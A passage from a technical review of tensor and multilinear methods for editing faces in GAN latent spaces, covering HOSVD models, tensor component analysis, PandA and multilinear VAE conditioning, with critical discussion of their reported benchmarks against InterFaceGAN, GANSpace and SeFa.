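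A complete table also requires many photographs, because their number is the product of the number of levels in each factor. One more viewpoint would have required 2,500 more photographs. Photographing every face under four kinds of lighting would have brought the total to 20,000. The HOSVD needs every cell, and Haas and colleagues left the treatment of missing photographs to future work, as Vasilescu had in 2009. The need for a full set also favours posed expressions, because it is impractical to wait for 100 people to show each emotion spontaneously at four intensities. The participants performed each emotion on request.

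### Fitting a new face

With a person vector p, an expression vector e and a rotation vector r, the 2021 model produces the code

τ(p, e, r) = C ×₂ pᵀ ×₃ eᵀ ×₄ rᵀ,

where C is the core. For simplicity, this leaves out the steps that return the result to the original coordinates and scale. The three vectors have 100, 25 and 2 entries, so 127 numbers have to describe a code of 9,216.

To edit a new face, one first has to find its three vectors. The core and the bases stay fixed, and the procedure alternates between the unknowns:

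1. Start with guesses for p, e and r.
2. Hold e and r fixed and multiply the core by them. The result is a matrix A, and the code is now approximately Ap, so ordinary least squares gives a new p.
3. Find a new e in the same way with p and r fixed, and then a new r with p and e fixed.
4. Repeat until the vectors stop changing.

Each edit then replaces one vector. To turn the head, for example, one changes r, keeps p and e, and sends the resulting code to the generator.

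A solution that fits a code closely can still produce a bad edit. In the first small table, each coordinate of a code is a person's number times an expression's number, which is 1 for neutral and 3 for a smile. Suppose a new person, Dana, has a neutral code of (4, 4). The correct solution is 4 for Dana and 1 for the expression, but 8 and 0.5 also reproduce the code exactly, as do 1 and 4. Setting the expression to 3 should give a smiling code of (12, 12), but the other two solutions give (24, 24) and (3, 3).

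Haas and colleagues therefore regularise the fit by adding penalties. A ridge penalty grows with the squares of the parameters, and a lasso penalty grows with the absolute values of the weights that the fit places on the training people, expressions and rotations. Both discourage extreme combinations of the training faces. In 2022, Haas and colleagues kept the ridge penalty and replaced the lasso with a penalty that pushes the weights for each factor to sum to one.

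To choose the strength of the penalties, they fitted the 2021 model to 90 people and set aside five for validation and five for testing. They measured three errors. The approximation error is the squared distance between the fitted code and the true code y:

‖τ(p̂, ê, r̂) − y‖².

Here p̂, ê and r̂ are the fitted vectors. The expression transfer error replaces ê with the known vector e* for the expression and keeps the other two:

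‖τ(p̂, e*, r̂) − y‖².

The rotation transfer error is computed the same way, using the known rotation vector. If the fit has encoded part of a smile in the person vector, the approximation error can still be small, but inserting the known smile vector will reveal the mistake. The transfer errors therefore better test whether each parameter vector represents only its own factor.

The approximation error changed little with the strength of the penalties, while the transfer errors changed more. All three errors were small with a ridge penalty of about 1. In the example images, the model without penalties was slightly better at reproducing the original face and at changing the expression, but when it had to turn the head, the output was no longer recognisable as a face. The model with penalties turned the head and kept the face intact.

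### The apathetic face

When Haas and colleagues reduced the expression basis from 25 dimensions to three, the four intensities of each emotion lay almost on a straight line. The lines for the six emotions met at a single point. The face at this point was neither the neutral face nor the mean face, and the researchers call it apathetic.

Some of the same researchers had already found an apathetic face in 3D scans from the same database. Its reappearance in StyleGAN codes suggests that it does not depend on one way of representing faces. It may still be specific to these 100 people or to how they posed, since both studies used the same performances. The apathetic face was also closer to the mean in the codes than in the scans. When an editor weakens an emotion along its line, the result approaches the apathetic face instead of the neutral one.

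### A separate model for each layer

Since 127 parameters cannot reproduce most codes closely, Haas and colleagues also tried a larger model. They split each W+ code into the 18 vectors that control the generator's layers and built a separate tensor model for each vector, which raised the number of parameters to 18 × 127 = 2,286.

The larger model's reconstructions looked closer to the originals, both for a face from the database and for two from elsewhere. However, each person now has 18 person vectors, one per layer, and nothing in the formula keeps them consistent, so the fit can combine one person's face shape with another's skin. This weakens the method's original appeal, which was that it described a person with one set of parameters in all conditions.

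### Turning heads

Haas and colleagues tested the 2021 model against two methods that add a single vector to the code, InterFaceGAN and GANSpace. They took 125 left-facing images from the validation set, used each method to turn the head to the right, and compared the results with the true right-facing images. They used four measures:

- the correlation between the pixels
- SSIM, which compares local structure in the two images
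- LPIPS, which compares features from a neural network, in one version based on the network VGG
- a second version of LPIPS based on the network AlexNet

The tensor model had the best median on all four, but the comparison favoured it. It had learned from the database used in the comparison, with the same two viewpoints, while the other methods' directions came from elsewhere. Haas and colleagues tuned how far each competitor moved the code, but this could not correct an unsuitable direction. The 125 images show only five people with 25 expressions each, and Haas and colleagues had already used data from these people to choose the penalties. The result is good evidence that the tensor model learned the rotation in BU-3DFE, but much weaker evidence that it turns heads better in general.

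In the example Haas and colleagues show, the tensor model preserved skin tone and gaze better than InterFaceGAN, and face shape better than GANSpace, but they note that every method slightly changed the person's identity.

### Emotion directions from the 2022 model

In their 2022 paper, Haas and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier model did not yet change expressions convincingly. They replaced the inversion procedure with e4e, an encoder that keeps W+ codes close to W to make them easier to edit. They also gave intensity its own mode, so that the first and fourth levels of anger share an emotion row and differ only in intensity. This assumes that the fourth level means much the same for anger as for happiness. The neutral face fits awkwardly into a grid of emotions and intensities because it has no emotion to intensify.

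They then cut the intensity basis to its first vector, which leaves a single number q for intensity:

ŵ = w̄ + q (C̃ ×₂ pᵀ ×₃ eᵀ ×₅ rᵀ).

Here w̄ is the mean code, and C̃ is the truncated core multiplied by the code basis. Because q multiplies everything that distinguishes a code from the mean, setting q to zero removes the person's identity along with the expression and leaves everyone with the same average face.

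For editing, Haas and colleagues avoid this by taking only a direction from the model. They choose the expression row e for an emotion and combine it with the average person vector p̄ and the average rotation vector r̄:

n(i) = Σ c̃(i, j, k, m) p̄(j) e(k) r̄(m),

with the sum running over j, k and m. The edited code is w + qn, where q now controls only the strength of the emotion. Adding n to the original code also spares the user from fitting the tensor model to each new face.

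The formula simplifies if the other bases keep all their vectors, because averaging the person and rotation parameters then has the same effect as averaging the codes. To find the direction for anger, one can take the average angry code at each intensity, subtract the mean code of the whole table, and sum the results with weights from the first intensity vector. Only these weights come from the HOSVD.

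In the second table, the average smiling code is (3.5, 3.5) and the overall mean is (2.5, 2.5), so the smile direction is (1, 1). Adding it twice turns either person's neutral code into their smiling one. In the first table, the direction is (1.5, 1.5), and the same change takes about 1.33 times this vector for Anna and 2.67 times for Ben. Averaging has removed the differences between their smiles, so the user has to restore them by adjusting the strength. The final edit doesn't use the core's ability to give each person a different smile, which was half of the argument for using a tensor.

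### How well the 2022 edits work

To check the emotion directions, Haas and colleagues generated 5,000 random faces, edited each one towards each of the six emotions, and ran an expression classifier before and after each edit. The edits for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise made the intended label more likely. The disgust edit raised the probability of anger as well as disgust, and the fear edit mainly raised the probability of surprise.

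Haas and colleagues attribute the two failures to differences between BU-3DFE and the database used to train the classifier, because the classifier made similar mistakes on the original BU-3DFE images. The tensor model therefore did not cause the confusion, but this does not show that the fear edit makes people look afraid. The participants' posed fear may have resembled surprise, in which case the model learned the posed expression accurately but its label was misleading.

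The happiness and sadness directions are also not simple opposites. Subtracting the sadness direction from the mean face produced a happy expression, but with a narrower smile and a more open mouth than the happiness direction produced.

The best quantitative comparison used a second collection, the FEI face database, with 200 people. Haas and colleagues inverted photographs of turned heads, rotated the heads to face the camera, and compared the results with real frontal photographs. They measured the visual difference with LPIPS and the difference in identity with ArcFace, a face recognition network, treating lower scores as better on both.

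| Method | LPIPS | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | 0.315 ± 0.003 | 0.402 ± 0.008 |
| Tensor model | 0.305 ± 0.004 | 0.372 ± 0.008 |

The tensor model's scores are about 3% and 7% lower. These gains are modest but more convincing than the 2021 results, because the tensor model was trained on a different database. The eyes also looked straight ahead after its edits, but not after InterFaceGAN's. The table has no score for an inverted but unedited frontal photograph, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining difference in identity comes from the inversion and how much from the rotation.

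For expressions, Haas and colleagues compared their tensor model with other methods only by eye. The tensor model gave a wider smile, GANSpace opened the mouth further, and InterFaceGAN fell in between. They judge the overall quality of their edits to be as good as that of both other methods. Computing the HOSVD took a few minutes once they had the codes, so most of the effort goes into obtaining a complete set of labelled photographs.

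### Later work

A brief search for papers from 2023 onwards found none that applies HOSVD to a diffusion model's latent codes. Newer editors tend to learn their controls during training. For example, *Towards Consistent and Controllable Image Synthesis for Face Editing* (2025) describes RigFace, which adapts a pre-trained diffusion model to follow instructions about pose, lighting and expression while keeping the person's identity.

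HOSVD models of 3D faces are older than the work on StyleGAN, and Haas and colleagues cite several that reconstruct faces or transfer expressions. At least one newer generative model of 3D faces, described in *Toward Mesh-Invariant 3D Generative Deep Learning with Geometric Measures* (2023), uses a simpler method. To transfer an expression, it subtracts the code of a person's neutral face from the code of the same person's expressive face, then adds the code of someone else's neutral face.

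Labelled tables have remained useful even without tensor models. *Synthetic Face Datasets Generation via Latent Space Exploration from Brownian Identity Diffusion* (2024) projected images from Multi-PIE, a database of people photographed with different poses, lighting and expressions, into a latent space. Haas and colleagues built their tensors from this kind of data. The 2024 method instead used a linear classifier to fit seven latent directions, one for pose, one for lighting and five for expressions. It assumed that each change shifts the latent code by the same vector for every identity.

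## The view that factors can be separated without a complete labelled tensor

The HOSVD needs a complete labelled tensor. In *An Adversarial Neuro-Tensorial Approach For Learning Disentangled Representations* (2017), Wang, Shu and colleagues give this as the main reason methods like TensorFaces have been limited to databases recorded under strictly controlled conditions.

Researchers have tried to use the multilinear model without a complete labelled tensor. Some decompose tensors that a generator already produces, which requires no labels. Others build multilinear structure into a model and learn its parameters from unlabelled photographs or from a labelled tensor with missing entries.

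### The tensor inside a generator

A convolutional generator produces an image in stages. Each stage outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each channel gives the strength of one learned feature at every position. For every generated image, these numbers, called activations, form a tensor with modes for channel, height and width.

Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2021) argue in *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs* for decomposing this tensor without flattening it. GANSpace flattens it into a vector before applying PCA, which mixes variation between channels with variation between positions. Oldfield and colleagues instead find a separate basis for each mode. From research on style transfer, they expected the channel basis to control style, such as hair colour and lighting, and the height and width bases to control geometry, such as the direction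 a head faces.

They compute the bases as follows:

1. Generate M images from random codes and record the activation tensor Zₘ of each at an early layer.
2. Subtract the mean activation tensor Z̄ from each one.
3. For each mode n, unfold the results and add up their products to get the scatter matrix Sₙ = Σₘ (Zₘ₍ₙ₎ − Z̄₍ₙ₎)(Zₘ₍ₙ₎ − Z̄₍ₙ₎)ᵀ.
4. Take the left singular vectors of Sₙ as the basis for mode n.

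Stacking the centred tensors gives a tensor with a fourth mode for the samples, and Sₙ is the mode-n unfolding of this tensor multiplied by the unfolding's transpose. The procedure is therefore Tucker's Method I without a basis for the samples. Oldfield and colleagues keep every basis vector, so a single pass is enough.

Oldfield and colleagues run most of their experiments on ProgGAN, a GAN that takes in the latent code only at its first layer. *MddGAN* (Avgeridis, 2022) describes the output of that layer as a 4 × 4 grid with 512 channels. Each direction that PCA finds on the flattened tensor therefore has 8,192 numbers, while a channel vector has 512 and a height or width vector has four. If the layer that Oldfield and colleagues decomposed has the same size, as the ranks in their experiments suggest, the height and width bases contain only four vectors each. This makes the search for a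 useful direction short, but limits the kinds of geometry the bases can represent.

### Edits along one mode and across modes

An edit begins as a tensor Z′ of the same shape as the activations. To use one channel vector u, Oldfield and colleagues set

Z′(c, h, w) = αu(c),

which changes the channels by the same amounts at every position. A height vector v gives αv(h) instead, a pattern that varies from row to row and is the same in every column and channel. They also multiply vectors from all three modes:

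Z′(c, h, w) = αu(c)v(h)s(w).

This "multilinear mixing" changes particular channels in particular rows and columns. In the example images, it changes the size of the forehead and the shape of the face.

The generator takes a latent code as its input, so the method has to translate the edit tensor into one. A regression does this by predicting each number of the code from all the activations:

z(k) = Σ Z(c, h, w) W(c, h, w, k),

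with the sum running over c, h and w. Oldfield and colleagues fit W to random codes and the activations they produce, with a penalty on large weights. At the size given above, W would have more than four million entries, so they also restrict it to a Tucker decomposition of low rank. The best rank depends on the edit. Oldfield and colleagues found that turning and nodding the head needed a low rank, since a high one could add artefacts, but that multilinear mixing needed a high rank. The user has to tune it.

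Applying W to Z′ gives a vector z′, and the edited image is G(z + z′). Neither Z′ nor W depends on the face, so in ProgGAN a given edit, even a mixed one, adds the same vector to every face's latent code. The decomposition helps to find the vector, but the edit is ordinary vector addition, as it is with the emotion directions of Haas and colleagues.

This weakens the paper's claim that linear methods cannot obtain the mixed edits. A PCA basis that keeps all its vectors can express any edit tensor, including products. But PCA has no single component for a larger forehead, so a user trying components one at a time would probably never see it. In StyleGAN, the mixed edits worked best when Oldfield and colleagues also added Z′ directly to the activations, but there too they used the same Z′ for every face.

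### A test with three attributes

Oldfield and colleagues tested whether their directions change one attribute at a time. They generated 100 random faces with ProgGAN and edited each one separately for hair colour, pitch (nodding up or down) and yaw (turning left or right). Microsoft's Azure face service then estimated all three attributes in the original and edited images. The table gives the average absolute change in each attribute after each edit with the tensor method.

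| Edit | Change in blond hair score | Change in pitch | Change in yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 0.53 | 4.05° | 3.48° |
| Pitch | 0.10 | 9.70° | 2.59° |
| Yaw | 0.13 | 4.52° | 26.02° |

The diagonal entries are the intended changes, and the other six are side effects. Because these are in different units, Oldfield and colleagues normalise each column before averaging the six side effects. They call this average the mean of the off-diagonals (MOD). Dividing each column by its largest entry reproduces all four of their published scores. A score of zero would mean that no edit changed either of the other two attributes.

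| Method | How it finds directions | MOD |
|---|---|---|
| Voynov and Babenko | trains an extra network to search for diverse changes | 0.48 |
| GANSpace | applies PCA to flattened activations | 0.47 |
| SeFa | decomposes the generator's weights | 0.39 |
| Tensor component analysis | finds a basis for each mode | 0.26 |

The tensor method clearly has the lowest score, but single entries account for much of its lead. GANSpace's pitch edit changed the hair score by 0.42, almost as much as its hair edit did, and this alone accounts for about half of its gap to the tensor method. More than half of SeFa's gap comes from its hair edit, which changed pitch by 8.45°. Choosing a different direction for one attribute could therefore have greatly changed the score of either method.

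Oldfield and colleagues made those choices by eye, looking through each method's directions and picking one for each attribute. For their own method they took the third channel vector for hair, the third height vector for pitch and the first width vector for yaw. They also set the length of each step by hand, so that all methods would produce similar intended changes. The changes were not similar for pitch, where Voynov and Babenko's direction moved the head by only 5.39°, compared with over 9° for the other methods. That method's yaw edit changed pitch more, by 8.03°, so the direction chosen for pitch was a poor match for that attribute.

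The test also covers only three attributes, so an edit that changed the person's age or sex while turning the head would still score well. Because the changes are absolute values, random errors in Azure's estimates never cancel out, and some of the 4° that the tensor method's hair edit adds to pitch may be noise. The scores are reasonable evidence that this method can supply three fairly clean directions in one generator. They are little evidence of how often its basis vectors are clean, because nobody scored the ones that were not picked.

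### Parts and appearances

A later method keeps the channel mode but merges height and width into a single mode for position. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear Models of Parts and Appearances in Generative Adversarial Networks*, call it PandA and first presented it at a conference in 2023. For each image i they unfold the activations into a matrix Zᵢ with one row per channel and one column per position, and write it as

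Zᵢ ≈ AΛᵢPᵀ.

The columns of A are appearances, such as a colour or a texture, and those of P are parts, such as the eyes or the background. All images share A and P, while the matrix Λᵢ gives the amount of each appearance in each part of image i. This is a Tucker decomposition of the whole collection that compresses the channel and position modes but leaves the image mode uncompressed.

The method minimises

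Σᵢ ‖Zᵢ − A(AᵀZᵢP)Pᵀ‖²,

on the condition that no entry of P is negative. A good reconstruction also pushes the columns of P towards being perpendicular. Two vectors without negative entries can only be perpendicular if they never both have a positive entry in the same place, since otherwise their products would add up to more than zero. Together the two properties force the parts to occupy separate regions, and no one has to outline the eyes beforehand.

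The algorithm initialises A with the leading singular vectors of the channel unfolding and P with small random numbers. It then takes a gradient step in P, sets any negative entries of P to zero, takes a gradient step in A, and repeats these updates.

To give part k more of appearance j, one changes the activations to

Zᵢ + αaⱼpₖᵀ,

where pₖ is normalised, and runs the remaining layers of the generator. Nothing has to go back to the latent code. The edit enters only at the positions that belong to the part, and a user can also draw a region by hand, for example to open one eye and leave the other closed.

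Oldfield and colleagues measured how far edits spill over with a ratio they call ROIR. For each image it divides the size of the pixel changes outside the target region by the size of the changes inside:

ROIR = ‖(1 − M) ∗ (X − X′)‖ / ‖M ∗ (X − X′)‖.

Here X and X′ are the images before and after the edit, M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and ∗ multiplies matching entries. The table gives the average scores over 10,000 faces per edit, and the training time in minutes for the methods designed for local editing. A lower score means a more local edit.

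| Method | Eyes | Nose | Open mouth | Smile | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 2.80 | 4.89 | 3.25 | 2.44 | – |
| SeFa | 5.01 | 6.89 | 3.45 | 5.04 | – |
| StyleSpace | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.24 | 2.06 | 177 |
| LowRankGAN | 1.78 | 5.07 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 324 |
| ReSeFa | 2.21 | 2.92 | 1.69 | 1.87 | 348 |
| PandA | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.87 |

PandA has the lowest average for every edit, though its lead over StyleSpace for the eyes and the open mouth is small compared with the spread between images. GANSpace and SeFa search for changes to the whole image, so their high scores are unsurprising. Even PandA's scores are slightly above 1, so the total change outside the region was larger than the change inside it. The outside covers far more pixels, so the average change per pixel was smaller there.

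PandA's speed is the more striking result: it learns all its parts at once in under a minute. The competing local methods need computationally intensive gradient calculations, semantic masks or a region that the user specifies, and they must be optimised separately for each region.

A low ROIR is not always desirable. Oldfield and colleagues point out that an edit that removes a tree leaves its shadow on the ground. Editing the latent code can in principle remove both, because the code determines the whole image, but the ROIR would then be worse. Editing activations also produced visible artefacts more often than editing latent codes did.

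### Architectural axes and human factors

One objection to both methods is that channel, height and width are axes of the network's architecture, which engineers chose before training the generator on faces. An untrained generator has the same three modes, and a decomposition would return a basis for each. Without labels, someone again has to look at the images to decide what a direction does.

The evidence partly supports the objection. In the 2021 experiments, channel edits mostly changed colours and left the pose alone, and Oldfield and colleagues report that they frequently found at least one of the main geometric directions in the relevant spatial basis. A plausible reason for this match is that nodding moves the features of an upright face up and down the grid, while turning moves them sideways. If the faces were tilted, each movement would involve both axes, so the match depends on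 how the photographs were cropped as well as on the generator.

Translating an edit back into a latent code weakens the separation further. A pure channel edit has no spatial pattern, but the code the regression finds for it may well change the spatial pattern too. The hair edit that also changed pitch is consistent with this.

This decomposition cannot give smile and identity their own parameters, whereas the table of Anna, Ben and Chloe does, because neither factor corresponds to a single mode of the activations. A smile changes geometry by moving the corners of the mouth, and texture by creating folds and showing teeth. Identity also involves both, through the shape of the skull and the colour of the skin.

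Height and width are not even a good description of regions. Suppose hair surrounds the face in a small 3 × 3 grid:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | hair | hair | hair |
| Middle | hair | face | hair |
| Bottom | neck | neck | neck |

If a product v(h)s(w) covers the hair, v must be non-zero at the middle row, because there is hair at the sides, and s must be non-zero at the centre column, because there is hair on top. The product is then also non-zero at the centre, where the face is, so one height vector and one width vector cannot pick out the hair exactly.

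The 2024 paper reports the same problem in practice. Oldfield and colleagues found that multilinear PCA with separate height and width modes failed to capture meaningful regions. Merging the two modes did not help on its own, because the parts still spread over the whole image. Only the version that also banned negative entries found separate regions such as eyes. The improvement therefore came partly from giving up two of the architecture's axes and partly from an added assumption about the parts.

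PandA's shared parts depend on alignment too. For one set of positions to cover the eyes in every image, the eyes have to be in roughly the same place. This works for cropped portraits but less well for extreme poses, cats or cars. Oldfield and colleagues therefore add an optional step that adjusts the parts to each image by grouping positions with similar activations. At layers with large grids, the original step sometimes grouped a cat's face with its ears. The 2024 version reduces this by comparing only positions that are among each other's nearest neighbours.

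The evidence is stronger for the channel mode. Oldfield and colleagues tried PandA on five generators with quite different designs and often found an appearance vector for "background" in all of them. Adding it to a region removed the object there and filled the space with a suitable background. They illustrate this with selected images, so it is unclear how regularly the edit works, but the result suggests that some channel directions match concepts people use. Separating what appears from where it appears is useful for recolouring hair or repainting a wall, but it doesn't separate a person's identity from their expression.

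### Modes in unlabelled data

Another approach gives each photograph a person vector and an expression vector without being told who is in it or what their face is doing. Mengjiao Wang, Yannis Panagakis and others proposed such a method in *Disentangling the Modes of Variation in Unlabelled Data* (2017). As Avgeridis explains it, the method models photograph i as

xᵢ = B ×₂ aᵢ ×₃ bᵢ,

where all photographs share the tensor B, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two vectors that belong to photograph i. The difference from the HOSVD of a table is that every photograph has its own pair. Nothing requires two pictures of Anna to have the same person vector.

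The fitting procedure alternates between the vectors and the basis:

1. Use an SVD of all the photographs to find a starting basis and a list of coefficients for each photograph.
2. Rearrange each list as a grid, with as many rows and columns as the two vectors have entries, and take the grid's leading singular vectors as aᵢ and bᵢ.
3. Find the orthonormal basis that best reproduces the photographs from the products of these vectors, and compute new coefficients.
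4. Repeat the second and third steps until the reconstruction error is small enough.

The method replaces labels with the assumption that in the right basis every photograph's grid has rank one. It also needs the number of factors and the length of each vector. In one example, with 2,000 photographs of 200 people with 10 expressions, Avgeridis sets the lengths to 10 for expression and 50 for identity. Only the lengths distinguish one factor from the other in the equation, so if they were equal, exchanging the two modes would change nothing.

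Wang and colleagues later criticised this method, which three of them had helped to develop. It cannot discover pose, so it must first warp every face to a frontal view, which leaves artefacts. They add that the estimation problem may be ill-posed, meaning the data may not determine a single stable answer.

MddGAN, which Avgeridis developed for his bachelor's thesis at the University of Athens, applies the same decomposition to a generator's weights. It treats the weight matrix of the first layer that processes the latent code like a collection of photographs. This produces a grid of latent directions, in which directions that share an axis are supposed to change related things. For one StyleGAN2 model, Avgeridis arranged the 512 directions as 16 × 32.

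He judges the edits to be at least as good as those of InterFaceGAN and SeFa. The grouping is harder to justify, because each "photograph" here is the set of weights for one output of a layer, and there is no evident reason why such a set should be the product of, say, an expression vector and an identity vector. The number and length of the axes are also chosen by trial and error, and different choices produce different edits.

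### Multilinear structure in a trained network

Wang and colleagues' own solution was to train a neural network whose decoder is multilinear. They used photographs from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, and published a journal version in 2019. An encoder turns each photograph into separate vectors for lighting (9 numbers), expression (15) and identity (80), along with a pose, a background and a mask for the face. For faces seen nearly from the front, the decoder equation is

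x = Q ×₂ z_light ×₃ z_expression ×₄ z_identity.

A second equation uses the same expression and identity vectors to reproduce the face's shape in three dimensions:

s = B ×₂ z_expression ×₃ z_identity.

The tensors Q and B start out random, and training adjusts them together with the encoder. The direction each patch of skin faces does not depend on the lighting, so the network predicts it from Q with the lighting vector replaced by a constant.

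The network applies pose as a rotation instead of treating it as another mode. It multiplies every expression number by every identity number, arranges the 1,200 products in three rows, and multiplies these by a 3 × 3 rotation matrix. Convolutional layers then generate the image of the turned head. This way, the multilinear model doesn't have to represent how features such as the nose move across the image as the head turns, which was where TensorFaces gained least.

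No person labelled the photographs, and Wang and colleagues call the method unsupervised "with pseudo-supervision". The qualification matters because, before training, they fitted a 3D morphable model to every photograph. This is a statistical model of heads that already has separate parameters for identity (157 here) and expression (28). Training then rewards the network if its identity and expression vectors predict these parameters. It also rewards the network for keeping the same person in the reconstruction, as measured by a trained face recognition network.

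The separation of identity from expression therefore comes largely from a model that other people had built for that purpose. However, Wang and colleagues report that the vectors separated well only after they supplemented these targets with losses that enforce the two equations above, so multilinear structure also seems to help. The finished network can copy a facial expression from one ordinary photograph to another by exchanging a single vector, without a laboratory database or a labelled set of expressions.

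### Filling gaps in a labelled table

If labels exist but some combinations are missing, a multilinear model can try to predict the missing ones. Georgopoulos, Chrysos and colleagues (2020), in *Multilinear Latent Conditioning for Generating Unseen Attribute Combinations*, built this into a VAE. Instead of using one distribution for all latent codes, their model gives each combination of labels its own normal distribution, with the mean

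μ(y₁, y₂) = W₁y₁ + W₂y₂ + T ×₂ y₁ ×₃ y₂.

If y₁ encodes a digit and y₂ a colour, each as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the right label, then W₁y₁ is a vector for the digit and W₂y₂ is a vector for the colour. The last term, an interaction, adjusts the mean for this digit in this colour.

With no restriction on T, the interaction for each combination is a separate set of numbers. Training never touches the numbers for an orange 2 if there are no orange 2s. Georgopoulos and colleagues therefore write T as a CP or Tucker decomposition of low rank. In the CP version, the interaction is

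U₁((U₂ᵀy₁) ∗ (U₃ᵀy₂)).

The short vectors U₂ᵀy₁ and U₃ᵀy₂ represent the digit and the colour. The model can learn the vector for 2 from the purple and green 2s and the vector for orange from the other orange digits, then multiply them to get a code for an orange 2, even if the training data contains none.

They tested this by removing one combination of attributes from each of three datasets: orange 2s from coloured handwritten digits, orange bags from coloured pictures of clothing, and smiling women from CelebA. They used a classifier to check whether the generated images had the intended attributes. The baseline was a conditional VAE, which receives the labels as an extra input.

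| Missing combination | Attribute checked | Conditional VAE | CP version | Tucker version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange 2 | digit | 11.5% | 68.1% | 95.1% |
| | colour | 49% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Orange bag | object | 13.9% | 70.3% | 84.6% |
| | colour | 23% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Smiling woman | sex | 18% | 96.4% | 99.4% |
| | smile | 7.6% | 94% | 93.5% |

The new models clearly work, but the baseline could not have succeeded. Georgopoulos and colleagues gave it one label for each whole combination, so "orange 2" was as unrelated to "green 2" as to "purple 7", and its weights for "orange 2" were never trained. A fairer baseline would get digit and colour as separate labels. The comparison above omits the simplest such baseline, which drops the interaction and uses only W₁y₁ + W₂y₂. The table therefore shows that sharing parameters between combinations is essential, but not whether the multiplicative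 interaction is also needed.

They ran two other experiments on that question. In one, they coloured digits red and blue and then swapped the colour labels of all the odd ones, so that "red" meant red for a 4 and blue for a 5. The model without an interaction could not learn this because it can assign only one shift to each colour label. The full model learned it and also produced the missing red 2. The other experiment used real faces and left out smiles with a closed mouth. The model without an interaction drew teeth, while the full model drew closed mouths. The evidence in both cases consists of sample images. Because the first data set was designed so that addition would fail, the closed smiles are better evidence that an interaction helps with natural factors.

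There is a difficulty with filling gaps this way, and the small tables from earlier make it visible. Suppose Ben's smile is missing:

| Person | Neutral | Smile |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | ? |

If smiling adds 2 to everyone's code, the answer is 4. If it multiplies everyone's code by 3, the answer is 6. The formula for μ contains both kinds of term, so it can fit the three known numbers while predicting 4, 6 or anything else. The experiments with smiling women and closed smiles have the same form, with two attributes of two values each and one combination missing. Their success must therefore depend partly on which solution training happened to reach. The prediction for the orange 2 has better support, because the training data includes 2s in two other colours for comparison.

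Georgopoulos and colleagues also removed more of the 30 combinations of digit and colour.

| Missing combinations | Digit correct | Colour correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| 6 | 94.5% | 82.7% |
| 9 | 90% | 88.4% |
| 15 | 50.4% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 15.8% | 81.2% |

With nine combinations missing, the model still drew the right digit 90% of the time. With 20 missing, it did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Only ten combinations remain in that case, so each digit appears in just one colour on average. Each colour still appears with about three digits, which may be why the colours stayed accurate. For these simple images, about two-thirds of the table was enough. A table of faces has many more people than expressions, so the model would probably have the most trouble with people who have only one or two photographs.

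All of these experiments need labels for both attributes on every training image. In a last variation, Georgopoulos and colleagues withheld the colour labels and specified only that there were two colours. A second encoder inferred each digit's colour during training. The model still separated colour from shape and generated the two missing combinations, an orange 0 and a green 1, though the paper again shows only sample images. Two colours on a handwritten digit are about as easy to tell apart as any factor could be, so the result says little about whether the method would work with an unlabelled expression.

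## The view that one added vector per factor is enough

If smiling adds the same vector to everyone's latent code, a neutral and a smiling photograph of Anna are enough to predict Ben's smile from his neutral face, without a core tensor or a table of people and expressions.

Plain latent directions are attractive because they need few labels or none, and a direction found on one set of faces usually works on others. Some tensor methods also edit by adding a fixed vector, including Haas and colleagues' emotion edits and Oldfield and colleagues' ProgGAN edits. A critic can reasonably ask what the larger model contributed in these cases beyond a different way of finding the vector.

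### Three ways to find the vector

InterFaceGAN uses labels to find its direction n. Shen and colleagues fitted a boundary, nᵀz = 0, between the latent codes of high-scoring and low-scoring faces, and n is perpendicular to it. Moving along n is the shortest way across the boundary, because no other step of the same length raises nᵀz more. The label can be anything a classifier or a person can judge. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 flawed ProgGAN images by hand, found a direction for image quality, and repaired some faces by moving along it.

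GANSpace needs no labels until the end. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, apply PCA to StyleGAN codes as follows:

1. Draw random codes z and pass them through the mapping network to get codes w.
2. Compute the principal components of the w codes and make them the columns of a matrix V.
3. Edit an image with w′ = w + Vx, where each entry of x is a slider for one component.

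PCA would find nothing useful in Z, because the codes there spread equally in every direction. BigGAN has no W space, so Härkönen and colleagues apply PCA to the activations of an early layer and use regression to find the matching directions in Z.

Someone still has to look at what each component changes and name it. In a StyleGAN2 face model, the second component turned the head and changed the person's apparent gender. When applied only to the first three layers, it mostly just turned the head. Many of GANSpace's best controls therefore consist of a vector and a range of layers, which together define a direction in W+.

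SeFa looks only at the generator's weights. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, start from the first layer that processes the code, which computes Az + b. Moving the code by αn changes this layer's output by αAn, whatever z is. They look for unit vectors that make the change as large as possible:

maximise ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, subject to nᵀn = 1.

The solutions satisfy AᵀAn = λn, so they are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, and SeFa ranks them by eigenvalue λ, largest first. For example, if A triples the first coordinate of the code and leaves the second unchanged, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the first coordinate ranks higher. The eigenvectors are also the right singular vectors of A. *OptGAN* (2022) describes the method as approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to the codes.

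SeFa takes less than a second per model. Its weakness is that it assumes a large change in one layer's output will change the picture in a meaningful way.

### What the labels buy

Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN by editing 2,000 ProgGAN faces and measuring how a classifier's scores changed. The table shows the three attributes that were hardest to separate. A positive change in gender means the face looked more male.

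| Method | Edit | Gender | Age | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | gender | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN | age | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN | glasses | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| SeFa | gender | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| SeFa | age | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| SeFa | glasses | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

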